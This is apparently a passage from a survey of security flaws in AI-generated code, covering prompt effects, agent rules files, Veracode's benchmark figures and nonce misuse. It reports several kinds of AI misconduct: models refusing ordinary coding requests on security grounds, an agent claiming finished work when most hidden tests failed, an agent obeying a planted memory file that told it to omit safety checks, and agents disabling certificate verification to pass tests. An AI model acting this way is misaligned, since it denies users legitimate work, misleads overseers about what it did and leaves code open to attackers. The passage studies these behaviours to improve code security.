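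A model can also follow the wording of a request without improving the code. When a prompt contained the word "secure", GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often gave functions names such as `secure_ping()` but left their contents unchanged. GPT-3.5 added a hashing step to a task that only copied data from one variable to another. Some programs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 called security functions that did not exist, next to comments such as "securely verify the user session". The request evidently affected the output, but the models did not always identify what it required in a given program.

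Asking for secure code can also leave the user with no program. According to *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a test of C and C++ code, several models returned no code for some prompts, although ordinary coding assistants built on the same models answered them. Some of the models cited security concerns, and others explained the procedure without writing the code. An audit that ignores these responses will overstate how well a cautious prompt works for users.

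### A smaller effect, and a larger one

The security instruction in *Broken by Default* had much less effect than Tony and colleagues' best prompts. In April 2026, Blain and Noiseux reran 50 prompts on five models with a system prompt that asked for security best practices, protection against integer overflow and production-ready code. The average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%.

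| Model | Vulnerable, original prompt | Vulnerable, security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |

With 50 programs per model, two percentage points is one program, so the results for Claude, Gemini and Llama show no clear change. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the flaws are built into what the models tend to generate and that instructions do not remove them. They found the flaws with an analyser from Cobalt AI, a company they founded, and they present that analyser as the remedy.

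The instruction's effect varied by type of task, with modest gains in authentication and cryptography, where most tutorial shortcuts would fall, and almost none in memory allocation. A common flaw in the C code was the line `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* numbers. If *n* is large enough, the multiplication can wrap around to a small value, and the program writes past the end of the memory it reserved. The models omitted the check for this even though the prompt explicitly asked for protection against integer overflow. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply write what users ask for, but it does not show how they would respond if told to keep passwords out of the source code.

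A small average change can also conceal larger movements in both directions. A 2026 research poster, listed simply as *Poster* (2026), proposes scoring a prompt by its net safety gain:

net gain = share of programs fixed − share of programs newly broken

A net gain of four points could mean that the prompt fixed 4% of the programs and broke none, or that it fixed 20% and broke 16%. In the second case, the prompt would have a strong effect, but using it would not help a user predict whether a particular program will be safe. Blain and Noiseux report only the overall rates for each prompt, so their figures do not distinguish the two cases.

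Current agents respond more strongly. Sun and colleagues added one sentence to their tasks: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." In one part of the experiment, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each wrote 96 web back ends, and the researchers attacked the running programs. Some attacks tested for passwords stored in plain text or under a weak hash. The added sentence substantially raised all three agents' share of programs that both worked and withstood every attack.

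The same sentence had a large effect on the C and C++ tasks, but the surrounding code still mattered. Sun and colleagues prepared two versions of each project, identical except that similar code elsewhere was safe in one and unsafe in the other. Adding the sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 68% in the unsafe version and from 91% to 100% in the safe version. The agent could therefore write safe code for every one of these tasks, but in an unsafe project it failed on about a third of attempts even when directly asked for security.

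Better models may not be the only reason for the larger effect. The agents in this experiment could explore a project and run their code, and the back ends had to resist attacks on many kinds of weakness. Blain and Noiseux's models had to produce a complete program in one response. No experiment has given the older models and the current agents the same tasks and security instruction.

### Showing a secure example

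A user can also show the model secure code through *few-shot prompting*, which places one or more solved examples in the prompt before the new task. The examples make similar code more likely in the answer without changing the model's parameters. For instance, a user who wants to keep keys out of the source could paste in a function that reads its key from the environment, then ask for a new function that calls a different service.

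Tony and colleagues left this method out because few developers have a suitable secure example. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Can We Trust Large Language Models Generated Code?* on ChatGPT, Google Bard, GitHub Copilot and CodeWhisperer. They gave the tools problems in C++, C# and Python, first without examples and then with one or several that demonstrated secure practice. The examples reduced vulnerabilities in a range of tasks.

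Models may have lacked the knowledge they needed to write secure Chrome extensions. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) covers 140 extensions that models wrote from short descriptions, and attributes their flaws more to a poor understanding of Chrome's security rules than to the particular wording of the prompt. Yet the code improved when the researchers supplied secure code or spelled out security requirements, such as checking where a message came from. An example can lead a model to use a pattern it already knows but would otherwise omit, or it can supply one the model lacks. Only the first would support the view that models know better, and the improvement alone does not show which happened.

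In a large project, the existing code acts as a set of examples whether or not the user intends it to. In the web back ends, Sun and colleagues placed up to five finished applications beside the one the agent had to write, which did not depend on them. Compared with an empty project, unsafe applications lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and safe ones raised it by 4.4 points. Poorly protected credentials were among the weaknesses that spread most readily from existing applications to the new one.

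When the researchers told the agents to follow the existing style, safe neighbouring code helped more and unsafe neighbouring code did more harm. Compared with that instruction, warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced both the harm and the benefit. The agents seem to have relied less on neighbouring code overall, without getting better at telling safe code from unsafe code. When the prompt included the general security sentence, safe neighbouring code added little or nothing, which suggests that for these tasks the sentence and the examples led the agents to use the same knowledge.

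Copilot imitated the function above the cursor in much the same way in 2021. In both cases the model imitated code in the prompt or project, which the training data alone cannot explain. A supporter of the copying view would reply that the model learned to imitate its surroundings during training.

### Catching a flaw after writing it

The strongest evidence that models can recognise the flaws in their own code comes from asking them to review it. Blain and Noiseux selected 89 programs in which their analyser had proved a flaw by finding an input that would trigger it. They returned each program to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own programs, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18.

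This fits with the small effect of the security instruction. The instruction lowered the share of all programs that are vulnerable by 4 points, whereas the 78.7% is the share of known vulnerable programs that a model recognises on review. A model can recognise most vulnerable programs on review and still write almost as many after the security instruction, if it does not apply that ability when writing its first draft.

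A model may plausibly write a mistake that it would recognise a moment later in review. A reviewer has a finished program and only has to find faults, while a writer has to meet every requirement at once, and a general instruction about security does not identify the line where the danger will arise. Familiar code such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` also appears in countless examples, which favours repeating it. The copying view may therefore describe the first draft well.

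If reviews work as well on other flaws, a second pass should help far more than an instruction at the start. Suppose the model fixed every flaw that it caught and introduced no new ones. The share of vulnerable programs would be

64.8% × (1 − 0.787) ≈ 14%

compared with 61% under the security prompt. This is an optimistic figure, because finding a flaw does not guarantee a correct repair. It does suggest why criticism and improvement did so much better than the word "secure" in Tony and colleagues' test, where the model had to look for problems before it rewrote the program.

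The 78.7% is less impressive than it appears, because Blain and Noiseux report no reviews of sound programs. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Readers also need the false alarm rate to judge the reviews. For example, if a model flagged half of all sound programs and 64.8% of programs were vulnerable, about 74% of its flags would be correct, only nine points better than flagging programs at random.

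The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. They were the same five used in the prompt test, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The 89 reviewed programs came from 90 proven flaws, 68 of them in C code, where the typical error was integer overflow in memory allocation. Models would probably recognise tutorial shortcuts more often than such errors, but this test does not measure that.

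Sun and colleagues' reviews are more convincing on both counts. Their agents were among the strongest available in autumn 2026, and an answer counted only if it identified the specific error, so calling all code unsafe would not have helped. The recognition rate was still about 70%. However, these were also memory errors, and the question "Does it contain any bugs?" may have encouraged the agents to find one.

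In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In about three-quarters of the answers, the stated reason was that the code followed another part of the project, which contained a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause, but the experiment independently supports this one. Changing that other code from safe to unsafe lowered every agent's success rate, by 25 to 49 percentage points.

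### Security rules files for coding agents

Few developers will ask for secure code in every request, let alone run a separate review each time. A rules file is meant to make this unnecessary. It is a text file in the project, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that a coding agent loads at the start of each session and treats as guidance. A team could use one to tell the agent to read all keys from the environment and never disable certificate checks.

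Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file with four agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small web projects in areas such as payments and access control, with and without the file. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs, and Dhuri judged all of them to be false alarms without knowing whether the agent had the file. Since the agents made none of the mistakes the checkers looked for, even without the file, the test could not have shown that the file helped.

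Codex CLI passed 99% of the hidden functional tests without the file and 68% with it, while the other agents changed by less than 2.5 points. The file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from being carried out twice. The tasks did not ask for these keys, but Codex CLI's programs required them anyway and then failed tests based on the original task. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the work complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. A standing rule can therefore break a program when it conflicts with a particular request. A rule against hard-coded keys might do this when a task's tests supply no environment variables.

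If models write whatever they are asked for, asking for less security should make their code less secure. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote files that presented protective checks as bad engineering, with instructions for agents to leave them out. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with a Qwen and a DeepSeek model, completed up to 36 tasks in C and C++ projects. The share of secure answers changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points compared with having no file, and rose in four of six comparisons.

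Pairing the answers gives the same result. In 30 of 204 pairs, only one program was secure. It was the one without the file in 15 pairs and the one with the file in the other 15. This even split is consistent with chance variation between runs. The agents ran each task only once per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the files clearly did not control the agents' code.

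One of Claude Code's answers nonetheless illustrates the view almost perfectly. In its final message, it wrote, "As the project's CLAUDE.md asks, I added no extra null or bounds checks", and warned that malformed input could make the program follow an invalid pointer. Its code was insecure, although it had written a secure version without the file. By contrast, on another task DeepSeek described the file as adversarial in its reasoning and resolved to ignore it, but still wrote insecure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no reliable link between an agent's stated suspicion of the file and the security of its code.

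Neither experiment tested a file written to prevent tutorial shortcuts. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that such a file could help, because a single sentence about security improved their agents' code. But that sentence was in the task prompt, and an agent might give less weight to the same words in a file it read at the start of a long session.

### Demo, prototype or production

The most direct test of this view would be to change only the program's stated purpose, with no mention of security in the prompt. Hardcoding a key is reasonable in a five-minute demonstration but bad in a payment system. If the view is right, a model should write different code for each.

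No published experiment appears to have made this comparison while holding everything else constant. Blain and Noiseux asked for production-ready code, but they also asked for security best practices in the same prompt, so we can't isolate the effect of the stated purpose. GPT-4o's two answers in VS Code came from windows that differed in more than their implied purpose.

The question matters because users often know what the code is for but do not say so. *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) reports interviews with early adopters of these tools. Thirteen of them considered the generated code secure enough for their needs, mainly because they were not using it in production or for critical applications. A request from one of them may look the same as one from someone building a public service. If a model treats both as demonstrations,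 it will serve the first user well but put the second at risk.

A clean test would give a model the same task with three endings, such as "for a classroom demo", "for a prototype" and "for production", without mentioning security. It would also need a version with no stated purpose, to show what the model writes by default. The auditor would count working secrets and placeholders separately.

The test would need many programs. In the invented corpus of tutorials and applications, wording typical of an application lowered the chance of a hard-coded key from 24% to 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly

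*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.14 × 0.86) / (0.24 − 0.14)² ≈ 240

independent programs for each wording. Ten answers to each of two or three prompts would be far too few.

Even if adding "for production" to the prompt clearly lowered the rate of hard-coded keys, the model could still be copying, because a model that imitates its sources would also shift from tutorial code towards application code. The size of the drop would be more informative. In the same example, pure imitation could not bring the rate below 10%, the rate in the applications themselves. If the word "production" nearly eliminated hard-coded keys in a model trained on many carelessly written applications, the model would have to be drawing on more than average practice in production code.

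## The view that strong models have mostly dropped these shortcuts

A third view is that tutorial shortcuts are disappearing from generated code. Almost all of them sit on a single line, and current models avoid flaws that are visible in a single line, such as hashing a password with MD5, because the safe line is easy to learn and almost always right. Strong models should therefore rarely write these shortcuts now, though they still fail when safety depends on something elsewhere in the program, such as whether a piece of text came from an untrusted source.

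Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) states this division most fully. The company, which sells code scanners, argues that models handle surface patterns well, such as a call to a standard encryption library, but can't reliably follow user input through several functions or files. Veracode is concerned with every kind of flaw and draws a gloomy conclusion, but the same division would be good news for tutorial shortcuts alone.

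### Five rounds of one test

Veracode has run the same kind of test on models since July 2025, and its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes the method. Each of the 80 tasks is a single function with part of its body missing, and the model fills in the code from a comment describing what it should do. There are five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses.

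The four weaknesses are weak cryptography, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a program puts a user's text into a web page without neutralising it, so an attacker's text can run as code in another visitor's browser. In log injection, a program writes a user's text into its log file without neutralising it, so an attacker can use a line break to forge an entry.

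The prompt does not mention security. Veracode's own static analyser then searches each function that compiles for the weakness that the task invites.

| Round | Models | Average pass rate | Best model | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | Java, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 100 | 55% | Not given | 85.6% | 80.4% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 28.5% |
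| October 2025 | 20 | 57% | 72% | Over 85% | Not given | Under 14% | About 12% | Not given |
| Spring 2026 | Latest flagships | 55% | Not given | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% | 29% |
| July 2026 | 11 | 56% | 68% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% | 30% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62% | 73% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% | 31% |

The October 2025 average is the plain mean of the 20 published scores, and the category rates for that round come from a Veracode press release (2025). The July 2026 figures come from Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) and *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode (2026) announced the October 2026 average and top score. The breakdown by weakness and language comes from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), a critical reading of the company's results.

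In the table, models chose sound cryptography in most tasks and failed most tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, which seems to fit the third view well. But the share of sound choices in cryptography tasks rose by less than two points in fifteen months. If models dropped this shortcut, they mostly did so before Veracode began publishing.

### Whether the models got better

The average rose from 56% to 62% between July and October 2026, but the set of models tested also changed. Vonk points out that newer and stronger models joining the list could account for part of the rise. The average is a poor measure of a trend because it depends on which models a company selects.

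Comparing models from the same developer is more informative. In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73%. It wrote secure functions for about 19 more of the 80 tasks than Opus 4.1 did, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

OpenAI's models show no such climb over the same year. GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% in October 2025. GPT-5.5 led the July 2026 round with 68%, and GPT-6-Sol scored 73% in October 2026. One task is worth 1.25 points, so GPT-6-Sol's lead over GPT-5 Mini is less than one task. Veracode called 73% a record, up from a previous high of 68%, but its infographic for the July round, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), gives the previous year's best score as 72%. The best score has hardly changed in a year, although Anthropic has joined OpenAI at the top. The weakest models in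 October 2026 still scored between 44% and 50%.

The GPT-5 results suggest that reasoning before answering is one source of improvement. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which do this, scored 70% and 72%, while GPT-5-chat, which does not, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that this reasoning works like an internal code review. That would fit the earlier finding that models catch many of their own flaws when asked to check their work.

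Veracode also suggests that OpenAI trained these models on security tasks, but it tested neither explanation. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the results. In the July 2026 breakdown, reasoning models averaged 56% and the others 51%, a much smaller gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat. In spring 2026, Veracode found GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 no better than GPT-4.1, within the margin of error.

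Model size made little difference in Veracode's results, which averaged 53% for models with more than 100 billion parameters and 51% for small ones. Programming skill may be a better guide than size, since among the thirteen models in *Beyond Passing Tests*, those that solved more hard problems had fewer security issues.

### Averages that do not add up

Vonk noticed that the October 2026 figures are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores average 62.1%, which matches the headline figure, but the four categories average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%. All three averages should agree if each category and each language has the same number of tasks. The July 2025 figures have the same problem. The headline figure was 55%, while the categories averaged 48% and the languages 51%.

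This is more than a bookkeeping problem, because the third view rests on the contrast between categories. With equal numbers of tasks, a model's score is

score = (cryptography + SQL injection + cross-site scripting + log injection) / 4

GPT-5 Mini scored 72% overall, so its pass rates in the four categories add up to 288 percentage points. Perfect scores on cryptography and SQL injection would account for only 200 of those. The other 88 must come from cross-site scripting and log injection, so it passed at least 44% of those tasks on average. That is far above the published rates for those categories, which were about 12% to 14% at the time. If the October 2026 round kept the same balance of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol passed at least 46% of the tasks in those two categories.

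One likely explanation is that the headline covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns pool every model since testing began. Veracode's July 2026 figures support this. Models built for coding average 51% and general-purpose models average 52%. No mix of the two groups can average the headline's 56%, so the headline and the breakdown must cover different models.

If the category rates are running averages, a little algebra recovers the rate for the newest models:

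new models' rate = (all models × rate after − earlier models × rate before) / new models

Veracode had tested more than 150 models by spring 2026. The calculation below assumes 160 models before October and 18 more in the October round.

| Weakness | Running average, July 2026 | Running average, October 2026 | Implied rate for the 18 new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% | 91% |
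| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% | 90% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% | 45% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% | 18% |

The implied rates average 61%, close to the 62% that Veracode reported. This reconstruction is rough. Rounding in the published figures could shift most of the implied rates by about five points, and the rate for cross-site scripting by nearly ten. Pooling also can't explain the mismatch in July 2025, when there was only one round. But pooling explains the October figures much better than taking them at face value does.

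If this view is right, the newest models write secure code in about nine of ten tasks on cryptography and SQL injection, slightly more often than the published rates suggest. It would also mean that they prevent cross-site scripting in far more than 18% of tasks, and that log injection is the only category in which they nearly always fail.

### What the data-flow tasks measure

Even a correct rate for cross-site scripting would be weak evidence of whether a model can follow data through a program. Each task contains only a single function, so, as Veracode acknowledges, the model cannot tell which variables hold text from users. It can pass only by cleaning every value, whether or not that is necessary. A model that leaves the cleaning to whatever code calls the function fails the task, although a programmer on a real project might reasonably do the same.

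The gains in cross-site scripting may therefore come from another one-line habit. Vonk's example is writing text into a page with `textContent`, which treats it as plain text, instead of `innerHTML`, which treats it as part of the page's code. Vonk thinks log injection is different because it has no equivalent safe function. But removing line breaks from every value before logging it would prevent forged lines, and doing so doesn't require knowing where the value came from. Models seldom do this, perhaps because public code seldom does. The contrast between Veracode's categories could then reflect how common each safe line is in the training data, as the copying view holds.

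A proper test of data flow would give an agent a whole project. In 2025 Veracode thought it unlikely that language models would ever be able to trace data through a large application directly. That prediction looks less safe now, because when Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own code, the agents usually identified the exact memory error. Memory errors differ from unsanitized user input, but finding them also takes more than matching one bad line. But the agents had written these errors themselves, so a model's ability to find an error is a poor guide to whether it will avoid making it.

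Another study from July 2026 gives much lower figures than Veracode's. In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that Ilya Kabanov tested two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models produced working code in 83% to 95% of tasks, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and lacked the flaw the task was designed to invite. Even if the model with the lowest rate of working code (83%) also had the highest rate of answers that were both working and secure (36%), only 43% of its working answers would be secure.

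Veracode doesn't check whether the code works, so a model could pass by leaving out the dangerous step. The company checked a small subset by hand and found that this was extremely rare. The choice of tasks probably explains more of the gap, as it did when Lunghi and colleagues ran one model on three task sets.

Commercial interests affect both studies. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for Kabanov's, although Lagonsin reports Checkmarx's statement that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. Veracode designed its own tasks and sells scanners. According to Vonk, its October post concludes that a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner is better than a top model without checks. Because Veracode gains from bad results, its report of an improvement is somewhat more believable. The more serious limitation for tutorial shortcuts is that the four categories include weak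 cryptography but not hard-coded credentials or disabled checks.

### Weak cryptography: choosing the algorithm

Veracode's cryptography tasks test whether the model picks a sound algorithm. Models pass about 87% of them, or 91% on the reconstruction above. Most of the Stack Overflow encryption examples that Fischer and colleagues and Firouzi and Ghafari read were insecure, though both groups counted faults such as fixed keys as well as poor algorithm choices. Even so, a model that reproduced forum code in proportion to its frequency would probably have a far lower pass rate. Firouzi and Ghafari had already concluded in 2024 that ChatGPT could help with Java encryption if developers used it properly, though it did not replace expertise.

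Java is the exception, with an overall pass rate of 31% in October 2026, while the other three languages ranged from 57% to 64%. If each weakness had the same number of tasks, models also failed at least a third of the Java tasks on cryptography and SQL injection, which are supposedly easy for them. Even if they failed every Java task on cross-site scripting and log injection, a 62% pass rate on the other two weaknesses would bring them to 31% overall, and any success on cross-site scripting or log injection would lower that 62%.

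Veracode suspects that public Java code is older and contains more insecure examples, but nobody has tested this by changing the training data. Java's age could also matter because the language still defaults to ECB, which makes the shortest encryption call the unsafe one. The Java rate is improving, and Veracode called Java the only language with a clear and consistent upward trend.

A pass rate near 90% for single functions also implies a lower rate for whole applications. If an application makes ten cryptographic choices, each safe 91% of the time and independent of the others, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.91¹⁰, or 39%. In practice a model tends to repeat its choices within a project, so more than 39% of applications would be entirely safe, but those with a flaw would contain it many times.

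Scores for individual models are less certain than they look because each model attempts only 20 cryptography tasks. A model that would fail 14% of such tasks in the long run has about a 5% chance of passing all 20, so a perfect score would not establish that the model had dropped the shortcut.

### Weak cryptography: using the algorithm correctly

A program can use a sound encryption algorithm and still fail to protect data. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked models for complete programs in Rust, a language that catches many errors at compile time. Each prompt specified the library and a sound algorithm, either AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. The models therefore had no opportunity to choose MD5 or ECB, but they still had to supply a key and a nonce.

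Both algorithms require a different nonce for every message under the same key. These lines show the unsafe version and then the safe one:

```rust
let nonce = Nonce::from_slice(&[0u8; 12]);   // always twelve zero bytes

let mut bytes = [0u8; 12];
OsRng.fill_bytes(&mut bytes);                // replaces the zeros with random bytes
let nonce = Nonce::from_slice(&bytes);
```

If a GCM program reuses a nonce, an attacker can combine two encrypted messages to learn how their contents differ, and can also recover the authentication key and forge new messages. The compiler accepts both versions because it checks the nonce's length, not whether the program has used it before.

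A fixed nonce is an example of a tutorial shortcut. Using twelve zeros as the nonce is safe in a demonstration that creates a new key, encrypts one message and exits, but it becomes dangerous when someone moves the same line into a service that encrypts thousands of messages under one key.

Elsayed and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder, with four ways of prompting:

- A plain request named only the task and the library.
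- A list of requirements said that the program must be secure, handle errors and compile.
- A reasoning prompt first asked three short questions, including how to generate keys and nonces securely.
- A security prompt named common mistakes and the exact library calls to use instead. It told the model, for instance, not to hard-code a key and to call the library's key generator.

They collected ten answers for each combination of model, algorithm and prompt, 240 in all. Only 56 compiled, 41 for AES-256-GCM and 15 for ChaCha20-Poly1305. Some programs called library functions that did not exist. GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder produced no working ChaCha20-Poly1305 program. The reasoning prompt did worst. About 4 of its 60 programs compiled, roughly a fifth of the rate for the plain request.

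Elsayed and colleagues say that models answered the questions about nonces correctly in prose and then failed to write secure code that compiled. This is weaker support than it seems for the idea that models know better than they write, because a compilation error usually concerns the details of a library, and a model can understand nonces while misremembering a function's name. Too few programs compiled under that prompt to show much about whether reasoning makes cryptographic code safer.

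An analyser the researchers wrote flagged at least one problem in 57% of the programs that compiled (about 32), most commonly nonce reuse. CodeQL found none of these problems, and its only two flags were false alarms. General scanners also tend to mistake the safe version above for a hard-coded value, because they detect the zeros but don't account for the next line.

The 57% also needs careful reading because the analyser's nine rules cover more than leaked or predictable secrets. One rule flags `unwrap()` on an encryption call, which makes the program stop if the call fails. That is poor practice in a server, but it exposes nothing by itself. Another flags a key read from an environment variable unless the program first passes it through a function that derives a key from a password. Reading a randomly generated key from the environment is the usual remedy for hard-coding, but this rule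 as described would count it as a weakness.

The study's 240 answers also amount to something closer to 24 independent observations, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 and ten answers to the same prompt will be nearly identical. The significance tests, which found that the type of prompt mattered and the choice of model did not, therefore probably make the results look more certain than they are.

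The programs offer little evidence on hard-coded keys. A program that encrypts and decrypts a message in one run can generate a fresh key and discard it, while a real service has to store the key between runs. The models are also no longer current, and newer ones may use the Rust libraries more correctly. Veracode tests neither Rust nor nonce reuse, so it is unknown whether newer models also handle nonces better.

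### Hard-coded credentials

If the third view is right, strong models should have stopped hard-coding credentials, since the flaw is obvious and the safe version is short. There is little evidence to test this, as none of the published audits discussed so far reports how often the leading models of autumn 2026 hard-code credentials, either by language or overall.

The 2024 Carleton study of seven tools comes closest to a comparison by model. Only CodeWhisperer had no findings in its 81 Python programs. The other six tools averaged about 17 findings per 100 programs, though the share of affected programs could be lower, since one program can contain several. In the 2026 study of fine-tuning and prompting, hard-coded credentials were the second most common weakness in Java, but that ranking doesn't show how often they occurred.

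CodeWhisperer hard-coded no credentials in 81 programs, which is encouraging, but its true rate could still be above zero. If a model hard-codes a credential in a share *p* of programs, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent programs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so the result rules out rates above about 4% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 programs with no hard-coded credentials.

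Veracode could have supplied better figures, but it left out credentials. They meet one of its criteria for selecting weaknesses, which is that an ordinary request, such as connecting to a database, has both a safe and an unsafe solution. Veracode also wanted weaknesses that its analyser detects accurately without human review. Credentials are harder to detect accurately because an analyser has to separate working passwords from placeholders. That may be why Veracode excluded them, though it doesn't say so.

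The only sample task in Veracode's report does not test whether a model hard-codes credentials. The model must complete a database query in Python, and the code above the gap already reads the database's address from an environment variable. Pearce and colleagues found that this kind of context nearly eliminated hard-coded credentials from Copilot's suggestions in 2021. Adding a credentials category would therefore require new tasks in which the model has to write the connection itself.

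Some indirect evidence points to improvement. The newest models did best in Truffle Security's 2024 test, and Veracode's results for SQL injection show that models can learn to prefer a safe pattern even when plenty of public code does not use it. But a model can write a parameterised query, the standard protection against SQL injection, without any information from the user, whereas a credential has to come from somewhere. The persistence of hard-coded passwords in Tony and colleagues' test suggests that success with SQL injection may not carry over to credentials.

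### Disabled checks

The only sizeable counts of disabled checks are for Flask's debug mode, from the Carleton study and Tony and colleagues' test. Both included tasks that did not call for a Flask application, so the rate among Flask applications must be higher than the rate across all tasks. Developers have since replaced all the models involved.

No published audit appears to give rates by model and language for disabled certificate verification (CWE-295) or cross-site request forgery flaws in code from 2025 or 2026. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Web frameworks such as Django block this by requiring a secret token with each form, but in Django a programmer can turn off the check for one page by adding `@csrf_exempt`.

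Ordinary benchmarks would probably find few cases of either shortcut, but that would be weak evidence that models have dropped them. Certificate checks are on by default, and if a test asks for one function and never runs it, no error occurs that would lead a model to turn them off.

Coding agents run their programs and see the errors. An agent whose request fails because of an unrecognised certificate faces much the same choice as the Android programmers who used an empty `TrustManager`. It can add the certificate to the program's trusted list, which keeps certificate checking on, or write `verify=False`, which turns it off. Either change can make the test pass, so training that rewards passing tests gives the agent no reason to prefer the first.

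An auditor could test this by giving the agent a small project that must fetch data from a server with a self-signed certificate, which no recognised authority has signed. The auditor would leave the correct certificate in the project folder, so that a safe solution exists, and count how often the agent's finished code disables verification. A similar test could start with a form that Django rejects because it lacks a CSRF token. As with credentials, about 300 runs without a disabled check would rule out a rate above 1% for that task.

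### Rates by shortcut

The best available rates cover different models, languages and definitions, so the rows below are not comparable with one another.

| Shortcut | Best recent rate | Models tested | Main weakness of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography: choice of algorithm | 87.4% of functions secure, October 2026 (Vonk, reporting Veracode's results) | 18 in that round, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol; the rate may also include older models | Single functions; category averages that do not match the headline |
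| Weak cryptography: nonces, keys and error handling | 43% of compiled Rust programs with no flagged problem (Elsayed and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Coder | Only 56 compiled programs, many probably near-duplicates |
| Hard-coded credentials | No findings in 81 Python programs for the best tool, 6 to 24 for each of the others (Morkonda and colleagues) | Seven tools from 2024 | Outdated models; the scanner may count placeholders |
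| Disabled check: Flask debug mode | No findings in 81 Python programs for the best tool, about 260 across all 567 programs (Morkonda and colleagues) | The same seven tools | Outdated models; one framework |
| Disabled check: TLS certificate verification | No published rate found | None | Short tasks produce no certificate error to get past |
| Disabled check: cross-site request forgery protection | No published rate found | None | Single functions seldom include a working form and login |

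## Whether insecure training code causes insecure output

The copying view holds that models write shortcuts because their training code contained them. Researchers can audit a training corpus for insecure code and check whether a model's output has similar flaws, but this doesn't show that the corpus caused them. That requires an experiment that changes the corpus and keeps everything else the same, which few researchers have run.

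### Insecure code in the corpus

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) audited The Stack v2. They checked its most heavily filtered version, about 87 million files, against World of Code, a research archive that holds the history of nearly all public repositories. For 19,944 files, a later version fixed a flaw on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The CVE list numbers flaws in particular products, whereas the CWE catalogue numbers types of flaw. The fixes covered 6,947 CVE entries. Many of these fixes should have been easy to include, because half of all the later changes traced in the audit dated from June 2020 or before, and the dataset appeared in 2024.

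About one in 4,400 files is affected. The true number could be higher or lower because the researchers searched for CVE numbers in commit messages. This search misses fixes whose messages don't mention a CVE, and it counts every file in a commit whose message does, including files that were never vulnerable.

The audit reveals little about tutorial shortcuts, because few people would file a CVE for a hard-coded key in a demo script. It may be more relevant that over half of the files in the filtered version had no earlier or later version, which Jahanshahi and Mockus take as a sign that hardly anyone used them. These files would include abandoned demos and course exercises, but also finished code that needed no changes.

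Scans for known bad patterns give higher rates. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) ran Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from the original Stack and found at least one quality issue in 4.98% of them. A fifth of the flagged functions, or about 1% of the total, had a security issue. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from another public dataset, CodeSearchNet, and 6% were flagged for problems that included MD5 and hard-coded passwords. The two tools classify issues differently. Bandit, for example, treats a web request without a time limit as a security problem, while Semgrep files it under best practice. An earlier audit cited in *Quality In, Quality Out* found quality issues in 39% to 97% of functions, largely because its tool flagged bad indentation and long lines.

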